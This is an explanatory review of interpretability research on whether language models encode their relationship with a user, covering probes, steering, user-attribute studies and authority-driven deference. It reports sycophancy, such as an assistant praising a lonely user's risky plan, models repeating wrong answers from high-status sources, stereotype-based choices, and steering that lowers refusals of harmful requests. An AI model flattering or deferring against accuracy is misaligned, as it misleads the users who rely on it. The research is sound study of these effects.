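# Do Language Models Represent Their Social Relationship with the User?

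## What it would mean for a model to represent a relationship

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train such models further to act as assistants that answer users in conversation. An assistant's answers depend on the user as well as the question. For example, it may discuss a drug dose more frankly with someone who says she is a physician, or criticise a poem more gently when the poet sounds lonely. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, want to know what causes these adjustments. The model may form an internal estimate of its relationship with the user, or it may only respond to certain words. If it does form an estimate, developers could in principle monitor and correct it during a conversation, for instance to keep an assistant friendly without having it approve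 of everything.

A hypothetical user is forty messages into a conversation with an assistant. She has written about a quarrel with her sister and a job she dislikes, and she now tells the assistant that it is her closest friend. She then asks it to approve her plan to resign on Monday and put her savings into a restaurant that an acquaintance hopes to open. The assistant answers that the plan sounds brave and that she should trust her instincts. Attachments like hers are common among people who seek out companion chatbots. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite a survey of users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which 88 percent of 145 participants called it their partner.

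### Four things the model might encode

The model might encode that the user is about thirty, is unhappy at work, and has savings. A model's user model is everything it encodes about the person it is talking to. These three facts don't involve the assistant, and they would stay the same if she took her plan to a bank manager instead.

A relationship variable would change when the user stops talking to the assistant and starts talking to a bank manager, because how close two parties are and which of them has the higher standing are properties of the pair.

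The model also has its own stance, which is how it behaves toward her, such as warmly or guardedly. A warm reply is caring and friendly in manner, whatever its content, so the assistant could have warmly told her that the plan was a mistake. Stance can vary even when the user claims the same closeness. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, gave several models the same intimate messages, and Claude-4-Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. But it was among the least likely to set boundaries when the messages were about the user's vulnerabilities.

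The fourth candidate is general knowledge of how people in such relationships talk. A model trained on novels and chat logs can write a convincing scene between two old friends without placing itself and the user anywhere on a scale of friendship. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, make this distinction exact. They study how people infer a relationship from what two people do together, such as biting from the same burrito, and they write the discomfort of an action *a* as

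discomfort(a | I) = risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ

Here risk(a) is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how intimacy takes effect. With γ = 1 and a risk of 0.8, the formula gives sharing the burrito a value of 0.72 when I is 0.1 and 0.08 when I is 0.9. The formula represents what Chen and colleagues, borrowing a term from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, call communal common ground, in this case the shared understanding that intimacy makes such things easier. The value of I for these two people is their personal common ground. In the researchers' system, a language model uses its general knowledge to propose alternative actions and score their risk, while a separate probabilistic model infers I. A chatbot's fluency in the way close friends talk therefore doesn't show whether it encodes how close this user is to it.

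The closeness a user feels is a different quantity from all of these, and researchers measure it by asking the user. It responds to the model's stance. Participants in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) rated their closeness to the AI 0.76 points higher when it was warmest than when it was least warm, though competence also raised the rating, by 0.41. *Tailored to you* (2026) also found that closeness rose slightly from session to session, with no detectable difference between personalised models and a control. A user can come to feel close to an assistant whose internal estimate of closeness, if it has one, has not changed.

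### Status, closeness and emotional disclosure

The vocabulary for relationship variables comes largely from linguistics. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman studied languages such as French and German, in which a speaker must choose between a familiar "you" (*tu*, *du*) and a polite one (*vous*, *Sie*). They traced the choice to two dimensions, power and solidarity. Power is the degree to which one person can control another's behaviour. Two people cannot both hold power over each other in the same area, and for centuries a master said *tu* to his servant and received *vous*. Solidarity is mutual. If A attended the same school as B, then B attended the same school as A, and solidary people use the same familiar pronoun with each other. The two dimensions can conflict, since a parent is both a superior and an intimate, and a child once had a reason to use either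 pronoun.

A user's status is her standing relative to the assistant, including the expertise and authority she claims. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (Katerenchuk, 2018) describes programs that infer rank from cues in text, such as hedging and politeness. The data sources include emails from the Enron corporation, where employees' job titles can be used to check the inferred ranks. A model trained on this kind of text could have learned the same cues.

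Politeness theory uses power and distance to explain how speakers soften unwelcome messages. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, treat the weight of such a message as a sum, W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the imposition is. Heavier messages call for more softening. Closeness makes D small, so a speaker who followed the formula would soften criticism of the user's restaurant plan less for a close friend than for a stranger. Affection may have the opposite effect. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, reports a later study by Brown and Gilman of four Shakespeare plays, in which characters spoke more politely as their affection grew. An assistant that softens criticism for its "closest friend" could be responding to affection rather than to closeness, and an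 experiment that raises both together cannot separate their effects.

Closeness is how intimate or distant the two parties are. Spencer-Oatey found that linguists had used "distance" for six different things, including social similarity, frequency of contact, how well people know each other, and liking. These usually go together, but not always. In one study she discusses, two teachers have taught a painting course together for ten years, and each is trying to get the other fired. A researcher who writes prompts for a language model has to choose which of these aspects to include, and two papers on "closeness" may have chosen different ones.

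Researchers can measure intimacy in text. For *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, Pei and Jurgens (2020) had annotators choose the most and least intimate of four questions at a time, turned the choices into scores from −1 to 1 for 2,397 questions, and trained a language model to predict them. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.87, compared with 0.62 for a method that used topic alone. They then scored about 80 million questions from Reddit, Twitter, books and films. People online asked close friends and strangers more intimate questions than they asked acquaintances, so intimate wording is a poor guide to how close two people are. Pei and Jurgens therefore distinguish intimate interactions, which can happen between any two people at a given moment, from intimate relationships, which have a history and an expected future.

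In emotional disclosure, the user tells the model about her own feelings or troubles. Social penetration theory, from psychology, holds that relationships deepen as people reveal more about themselves and as what they reveal becomes more private. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* draws on this theory and places deep emotions, particularly negative ones such as fear and distress, at the innermost layer. Disclosure is an act by one party, so it is more like a plain fact about the user than status or closeness is. It is evidence of closeness and can help create it, but it also happens without closeness, as when people tell strangers their troubles.

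### Why a relationship variable needs a pair

A physician has the same profession whether she is talking to a patient or a colleague, but her relation to the listener differs. The psychologists Cansler and Stiles, quoted by Spencer-Oatey, distinguish absolute status, a person's rank in a stable hierarchy, from relative status, which is high in conversation with a subordinate and low in conversation with a superior. An experiment that compares "I am a physician" with "I am a patient" without assigning the assistant a role changes both the user's profession and her relative status, so any difference inside the model could come from either. Assigning the assistant a role too makes it possible to vary the user's relative status while keeping her profession the same.

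| User speaks as | Assistant plays | User is a physician | User's relative status | Same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Patient | Yes | Higher | No |
| Physician | Physician | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Patient | Physician | No | Lower | No |
| Patient | Patient | No | Equal | Yes |

A measurement that tracks relative status across all four rows must draw on both roles, but it would not prove that the model computes something about the pair. If a physician scores 1 and a patient scores 0, subtracting the assistant's score from the user's gives 1, 0, −1 and 0 for the four rows, which is relative status. A researcher's measuring tool could do that subtraction itself, using two facts that the model stores separately. A shared role, which is close to what Brown and Gilman meant by solidarity, cannot be calculated this way, because no weighted sum of the two scores is high for both matching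 pairs and low for both mismatched ones. Most tools in this field can only take weighted sums, so they would find the shared role only if the model had already combined the two facts.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. The layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and much interpretability work assumes that properties of the text correspond to directions in that space. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) cautions that much of the work behind this assumption concerns static properties, whereas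 empathy and self-disclosure are relational and shift with the conversation.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a common form, applied to the residual stream at the last token before the model answers:

P(y = True | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To probe for closeness, a researcher would label some conversations as close and others as distant, fit w and b on part of this set, and test the probe on the rest.

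A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. The usual recipe takes the average activation over a set A of examples with the property and subtracts the average over a set B without it:

u = mean(A) − mean(B)

x' = x + αu

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two conversations in which the user treats the assistant as a close friend give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two in which she treats it as a stranger give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The difference between the means is u = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). A new conversation has the activation x = (2, 2). Steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 2.5), near the average for friends, and steering with α = −0.5 moves it to (0.5, 1.5), near the average for strangers. The same vector can also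 serve as a probe. Setting w = u and b = −9, which puts the dividing line halfway between the two means, gives the new conversation a score of 3·2 + 1·2 − 9 = −1. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, the result favors "stranger". The vector u includes every average difference between the two sets of conversations, even differences in wording alone.

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to choose a property in advance. Sparse features come from a search without labels. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, but with g for the function that sets weak signals to zero:

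f(x) = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training pushes the rebuilt activation x̂ toward the original x and penalises the number of nonzero entries in f(x). For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 directions, aiming to have 80 or 160 active at a time. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. A name such as "user expresses affection" is their interpretation and may be wrong. Researchers can also use features to steer a model. He and colleagues selected features that were active while a model refused a harmful request, and used them to push Qwen3 models toward refusing.

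### Reading a variable and showing that the model uses it

In the two-number example, steering with α = 0.5 raises the probe's output from 0.27 to 0.98. This increase is guaranteed because the researcher added the same direction that the probe measures. Evidence that the model *uses* closeness would have to come from its replies, by checking whether steering away from closeness makes the assistant tell the user that the restaurant is a risk.

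Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort scientists' notions of representation by how much they require. The loosest requires only that an internal state carry information, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. A stricter notion requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in a convenient format, but not that the model uses it.

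Philosophers of language models mostly require that level too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's criteria, which include that the system use the information to perform its task. Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, a condition that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts and *Representation in large language models* rejects as unnecessary. Error is a useful test whether or not the definition requires it. For example, if a user pastes in a love letter and asks for grammar corrections, a model might encode closeness between itself and the user and then become more likely to approve her plans. It would then be misrepresenting the relationship and acting on the mistake.

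Models do not always use the information that can be read from their activations, though the demonstrations so far concern variables other than the relationship with the user. *Representation Without Control* (2026) searched Google's Gemma for the distinction between settled gains and losses and those still on paper, which is known to affect human gamblers. The distinction could be read from a direction in the activations, even on new kinds of prompts, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices. The gap between reading and control can also depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could read which broader category a word belongs to in all four models it examined. The directions it found gave a fair degree of control over word predictions in two Llama models but only weak control in Qwen3 14B.

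Steering experiments need controls, since a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies whether models encode the correctness of answers, compared its learned direction with random directions and with directions at right angles to it. In Qwen2-7B, the learned direction shifted the outcome by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive push, and no other direction had a statistically significant effect. A failure to steer can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering left one model's rate of truthful answers to a "rival" at zero in 1,000 episodes per condition, but the rate was already zero without steering, so a push toward lying could not have lowered it.

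A probe can also work without identifying the parts of the model that affect its behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into sparse features and intervened on them. The features most closely aligned with the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1 percent of cases. Features chosen for both their alignment and how they activate flipped it in 17.6 percent. A developer who switched off the features most aligned with a closeness probe might therefore leave the assistant just as likely to approve the restaurant.

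## What models encode about who the user is

Most research on user models concerns demographic attributes such as age, gender, race, education and income, which describe the user alone and not the user's relationship with the model. But this literature is large, and researchers have already run into many of the ways a probe or a steering vector can mislead. Their results show what evidence a claim about the relationship would need.

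### Probes for age, gender, education and income

Much of this work goes back to a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues at Harvard, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Few datasets of conversations record the user's attributes, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot, and trained linear probes on its activations.

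The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its end. These probes identified the user's group correctly in 94 to 98 percent of cases. Control probes, which were intended for steering, used the activation at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence, and were correct in 91 to 96 percent of cases. The researchers used a control probe's weights for a chosen group as a steering vector at several layers, which changed the chatbot's replies.

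The researchers also built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that displayed the chatbot's estimate of each attribute and let the user change it. Some participants were uneasy about this because a poor user would have to mark herself as poor.

A probe's output can differ from what a human reader would conclude. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated the gender probe and found that it gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. That corresponds to a score of about 2.75 before σ converts it to a probability in the previous section's formula. The phrase "dad of three" added 2.75 to the score, raising the probability to 0.996, and "mum of three" subtracted 2.75, lowering it to 0.50. Because the neutral score already favored men, the probe rated a user who had called herself a mother as equally likely to be a man or a woman. A closeness probe would also give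 neutral messages some score, and researchers would have to measure that before interpreting any single result.

### What a word count can do

The role-played users were meant to reveal an attribute, so the answer is in the text. Any network that carries the text forward will also carry words like "retirement" or "homework", and a probe can pick those up whether or not the model has drawn a conclusion about the user. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg measured how well the text alone predicts the attribute. He trained a classifier on the same conversations using only weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, without a language model.

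| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts, new writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95 percent confidence interval of the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores below that classifier. The word-count classifier scored 0.91 to 0.98 using only the user's messages. In the last column, it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that some of the cues come from the writing style of the model that played the user.

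Garg proposes to judge any probe by its place between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the ceiling set at 1, U is 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −0.24 for the education one. Garg puts little weight on these values because the floors are only 0.02 to 0.08 below the ceiling, so an accuracy difference of 0.01 or 0.02 changes U substantially.

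Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model nor rule one out. A chatbot computes its activations from the text, so anything a probe finds in them must come from the text in some way. The chatbot may well infer that a user is old, but word counts may also reveal the user's age, and on these conversations both give the same score. Telling them apart requires data in which the wording does not reveal the attribute.

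Probes can pass this kind of check. Garg applied the same method to published probes for whether a statement is true. A word-count classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers scored at chance (0.49) on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published probes, trained on the same material, scored 0.97. The wording of the number statements did not help classify the translation statements, so the probes must have relied on something else.

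### What steering still shows

Word counts cannot explain a steering result. The conversation stays the same, word for word, and only the activations change.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the Harvard group's steering work with causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause produces its effect through something in between. Here the cause is the user's attribute as it appears in the conversation, the effect is the reply, and the thing in between is a direction in the residual stream. The researchers first measured how the conversation changes the probe's output, in part by deleting single words from the user's message. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction and compared the replies to 120 requests. The shift had the same effect on the replies as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they shifted the activations toward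 higher socioeconomic status in small steps, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items. They found evidence of such directions in all the open-weight chatbots they analyzed.

They also tested their gender probe, trained on role-played chats, on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. It was right 89.5 percent of the time. This is a harder test than more role-played chats, but people on Reddit mention their husbands and wives, so a classifier that only counts words might do well too.

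It is less clear what the steered direction represents. It could raise the price of the suggestions just by making expensive things more likely to come up, even if the chatbot attributed no income to anyone. The match with stated attributes is some evidence against this explanation, but a user who says she is wealthy also makes expensive things more likely to come up.

Even if both links hold, the ordinary effect may not depend on them. A chatbot might encode the user's income in a direction that researchers can push, yet still base its everyday suggestions directly on a word like "yacht". To check this, researchers have to remove the direction while leaving the cue in the conversation.

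Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did so for film recommendations. They generated pairs of five-turn dialogues on the same topics. In one dialogue of each pair, every user message contained a hint of race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game, and the other dialogue had neutral filler in the same places. Both ended with a request for five films. They measured the internal effect of the hints as

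s = ‖A_cue − A_neutral‖ / ‖A_query‖

where A_cue and A_neutral are the activations at the last token of the request after each dialogue, A_query is the activation for the request on its own, and the bars denote the length of a vector. Across 50 pairs per condition in five models, s was often larger when the recommendations differed more. The highest correlation was 0.87, for hints that the user was Asian in Llama-3-8B. The correlation alone proves little, since a heavier hint could enlarge both quantities separately.

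The removal experiment is stronger evidence. For a direction d of length 1, removing it from an activation x means computing

x' = x − (x·d)d

Yan and colleagues did this while the model wrote its answer, with the hints still in the conversation. In the three models they tested, removal could suppress the hints' influence on the films, with little loss on general benchmarks. Removal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping. When a dialogue hinted at two attributes, they could remove one and leave the other intact only for some models and attributes.

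Removing a direction does not leave a model neutral about the attribute. In the previous section's two-number example, removing the direction of u = (3, 1) from the conversation x = (2, 2) leaves (−0.4, 1.2). The probe's score is then 3·(−0.4) + 1·1.2 − 9 = −9, which is firmly "stranger". A developer who deleted a closeness direction from an assistant could make it treat every user as a stranger.

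### Names, jobs and hobbies

Users rarely state their demographics, so later studies have examined what models infer from indirect cues. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) trained probes on 2,500 short messages in which the user states their gender, race and class, then tested the probes on messages that state none of these. The study covered four models with between 1 and 24 billion parameters.

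Each training message also described someone whose attributes differed from the user's. For example, a user might say that she is poor and her neighbor is rich, so a probe that only detected mentions of wealth would fail. The probes also worked on harder messages, such as a pregnant user's story about a poor Black man who gave her his seat at a bus stop.

The researchers then gave the models messages that mentioned only a name or a job. In Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the gender probe correctly ranked a random pair of male and female first names 98.9 percent of the time. For jobs, the gender probe's output followed the share of women in each occupation in US labor statistics, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in Qwen3 14B and 0.82 in GPT-OSS 20B. The class probe followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 in GPT-OSS and 0.40 in Qwen3.

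Garg's objection applies less to these probes than to the 2024 ones. A word-count classifier trained on statements like "I'm a woman" has almost no relevant evidence when a user says he is a plumber, so the probe must be using associations that the model acquired in training. But the model may associate gender with the word "plumber" rather than with the user. Older systems that represented each word with a single fixed list of numbers already encoded gender stereotypes about jobs. The job messages were all in the first person, so they cannot show whether the models treat "I'm a nurse" differently from "my sister is a nurse".

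Steering along the race direction changed the models' guesses about whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and steering along the class direction changed their guesses between Manhattan and the South Bronx. These questions ask about the attribute more or less directly, so they are a weaker test than requests for unrelated advice would be.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tried to separate what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest, since the role-played conversations of 2024 mixed the two. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user either stated an attribute in her introduction or gave no information, then talked for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that were neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with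 "no information" as one of the possible labels.

Stereotypical topics shifted the probes' predictions about the user in all three models tested. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe labeled the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and in 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. Sometimes the stereotype overrode what the user had said. The probe gave Llama users a gender other than their stated one in up to 38.6 percent of conversations.

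The researchers then used the probe's weights to push the activations back toward the identity the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the user's own group as the likeliest in more than 77 percent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned that group more often in their answers, though when the push was too strong, an answer consisted of nothing but the group's name. For users who had stated nothing, the researchers pushed toward "no information" instead, which generally failed. When asked for stories or recommendations, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Steering along the direction a probe uses to recognize missing information evidently doesn't make a model stop guessing, so steering to neutral may not fix an unwanted closeness estimate either.

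### Labels taken from the model's own answers

The researchers trained all of these probes on labels they supplied. If a model is wrong about a user's gender, a probe for the user's true gender measures something other than what the model has inferred. The problem is harder for closeness, because no survey or census records how close a user and a chatbot really are.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in the report *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* from the research lab Transluce, took their labels from the model's behavior. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, the model's revealed belief is that she lives in Japan, wherever she actually lives. To build training data, they wrote system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's message, covering 80 kinds of user attribute. In one example, the prompt states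 that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. They kept only the examples in which the model's answer reflected the attribute, which left about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.

They then trained a decoder, a copy of the same language model that receives activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as what gender the model believes the user to be. The decoder received activations only from the user's message. The question about calories does not mention exercise, so the decoder could succeed only if the model had carried the information forward from the system prompt.

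The researchers also tested the decoder on real conversations from the PRISM dataset. For the 8B model, it identified the user's actual gender in 61 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73 percent of cases, which was better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. These figures are modest for an attribute with two common values. The revealed belief was also hard to measure. When asked to write a story about the user, the model almost always made the main character a woman, whoever the user was. Of the prompts tried, only requests for an obituary or a Wikipedia-style summary box worked well, and only for gender in the smaller model. A model may have no single belief about a user that every question would bring out.

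Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder can read user attributes accurately and still be a poor tool for steering the model. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, then checked whether the model's own answers had changed to match. This worked for most pairs of attribute values when the decoder used activations from every layer. A decoder that used only one middle layer read the attributes about as accurately but steered poorly. The adjustments changed its answers to the target but changed the model's behavior much less.

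In a further experiment, the researchers traced, without using the decoder, which neurons (the individual units inside a layer) led the 8B model to name France, India or South Korea as the user's country. They found 14, 26 and 8 neurons respectively. When they strengthened the neurons for one country, the model's answers shifted toward that country, and so did the decoder's, although its training had included no such edits. This is good evidence that the decoder picks up information the model uses, at least for countries. Transluce's next system, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), first reduces the activations to a few active concepts, much like sparse features, and learns from ordinary web text without labels.

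Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, also let the model supply the labels, but they used natural conversations. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of some 58,000 texts, about half of them real chats and half adversarial prompts. They then learned two maps, A and B:

v = A h

h' = h_S + B v

Here h is the activation at the end of the conversation, and v summarizes it in 128 numbers. The activation h_S comes from a second copy of the model, which sees the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy, with B v added to h_S, answers as the first copy did. The second copy gets information about the user only through v.

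Their comparison of training data is relevant to most of the studies above. Probes trained on messages with explicit or stereotyped cues, as in Neplenbroek and colleagues' work, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every group equal weight. On natural conversations they scored 0.39 to 0.43. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which in natural conversations are the model's predictions rather than the user's statements. Even so, a closeness probe trained on users who say the assistant is their best friend could easily fail on users who never say so.

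Holmov and colleagues also edited v to change the model's answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78 percent of the answers, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random direction of the same size. Part of this advantage arises because B was trained on the same kind of multiple-choice question used in the test. The edits also changed 37 percent of answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted.

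Four of their 13 attributes are closer to the relationship than age or income are: whether the user trusts AI, tolerates its errors, talks in a friendly or hostile way, and means well. The four steering directions were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Steering the model toward "means well" also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A researcher who interprets a "trusting user" direction as closeness might therefore have found the model's estimate that the user is harmless.

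### When the model does not act on it

A model can encode an attribute and leave it out of its answers. In the conversations studied by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Gemma's activations represented nearly every user with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian. Yet when such users asked directly about their race, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of answers. The result was similar for users who had stated their age. By the end of the conversation, Gemma still rated the correct age group as most likely in about 90 percent of cases, but when users asked for advice that should depend on age, it mentioned the right group in only about 38 percent of cases and no age group in about 56 percent. Advice can take account of someone's age without naming it, so these figures understate how often Gemma used the information.

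Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose between two jobs for a user. It refused more than 98 percent of the time when the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman". When its stored memory included that the user played a sport associated with men, it answered, and it chose the male-stereotyped job in 82.7 percent of cases. Developers had apparently trained it to avoid acting on a stated gender but not on an implied one. The experiment shows only GPT-5's behavior, because its activations are not public.

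Hints that the user was White did not significantly shift the film recommendations in any of the five models that Yan and colleagues tested. Holmov and colleagues offer a possible reason. In a different set of models, they found that the default user, before any particular evidence, was male, European and middle-income. A cue that matches the default would add little information, so it would have little effect on the model's answer. Similarly, if a model already treats users as friends, researchers who compare a friendly user with a neutral one could miss the effect of closeness.

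### Four tests for a relationship variable

The work on user attributes suggests four tests for a claim that a model represents status, closeness or any other relationship variable.

*It can be decoded.* A probe or decoder should be able to read the variable from activations in conversations unlike those it was trained on. User attributes meet this criterion when the cues are clear. In natural conversations, accuracy is much lower and depends on whether the labels are the user's true attributes or the model's guesses about them.

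*It beats a wording-only baseline.* A classifier that sees only the words should do clearly worse on the same conversations. The 2024 probes fail this test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not run the comparison, but their name and job results would probably pass, since their training messages contained few words that could help the classifier. For relationship variables, the baseline has to see the whole prompt, because a system prompt that calls the assistant an old friend already states the relationship.

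*Changing the representation changes behavior.* Steering should change what the model does for the user, not just how it answers a question about her. The effect should be larger than that of steering a random direction or an unrelated attribute, and removing the direction should weaken the effect of the original cue. Representations of user attributes partly meet this test. Researchers have steered them in open models of modest size and changed the prices, film recommendations and stories in the output, but the edits often affect other attributes too.

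*A representation of the relationship varies when the user stays fixed and the assistant's role changes.* If the user is a physician and the assistant switches from playing her patient to playing her colleague, the output of a probe for relative status should change, but the output of a probe for her profession should not. The test also has to vary the user's role, as in the four-row table of the previous section. Otherwise, a probe that detected only the assistant's role would pass.

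None of the experiments on age, gender, race or income runs the role test, and a good probe for those attributes ought to fail it. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying a variable of the pair in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to rate nine assumptions about a user from 0 to 1. One assumption compares the two parties: that the user has more information about the situation than the model does. GPT-4o rated it 0.7 for a user whose boyfriend had deleted her photos, on the grounds that she had seen events first-hand. The researchers also trained probes on such ratings in open models, and steering along them changed how readily the models affirmed what users had done. But the prompts were collections of user messages, so only the user's side varied. A probe for "she knows more than the model" could therefore have learned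 to recognize users who describe their own lives.

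## Status and expertise

Researchers usually study status by measuring deference. They ask a model a question with a known answer, attribute a wrong answer to some person, and vary that person's status. A model that repeats the wrong answer more often when it comes from a physician than from a student must be using status in some way. In most of these experiments, though, the physician is a third party mentioned in the prompt, so the results concern the status of a source rather than the user's status relative to the assistant.

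### The same wrong hint from four people

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question came in five versions. One had no hint, and the other four ended with a line such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. All four recommended the same wrong option, so only the rank changed. The researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the option letters, without letting it write anything first.

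On questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's wrong hint reduced accuracy to 15 percent for Llama, 29 percent for Qwen and 34 percent for Gemma. Hints from people of lower rank changed fewer answers. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68. The prompt did not rank these people, so the models must have learned the order in training.

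An earlier study, by Joswin, Mammen and a different third author, found a similar order more widely. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters on algebra, law and medicine, and included endorsements of correct answers as well as wrong ones. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on the licensing questions, the endorsements changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

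| Endorser | Endorses the correct answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a first-year student endorsed an answer, accuracy fell whether the answer was right or wrong, and it fell more when the answer was right. The student's endorsement seems to have made an answer slightly less likely to be chosen.

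The size of these effects depends on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B answered 31 percent of the licensing questions correctly without an endorsement in this study, but roughly 60 percent in the later one. The physician's wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points here, perhaps because it was already close to the 25 percent expected from guessing and had little room to fall.

### Where the hinted answer takes over

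To find out where in the network the answer changes, Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the activation at an intermediate layer and turns it into a prediction as though that layer were the last:

p_l = softmax(W_head · Norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the activation at layer l, Norm rescales it, W_head gives every next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under the physician's hint, the hinted letter stays at least 0.05 more probable than the correct one starting at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen.

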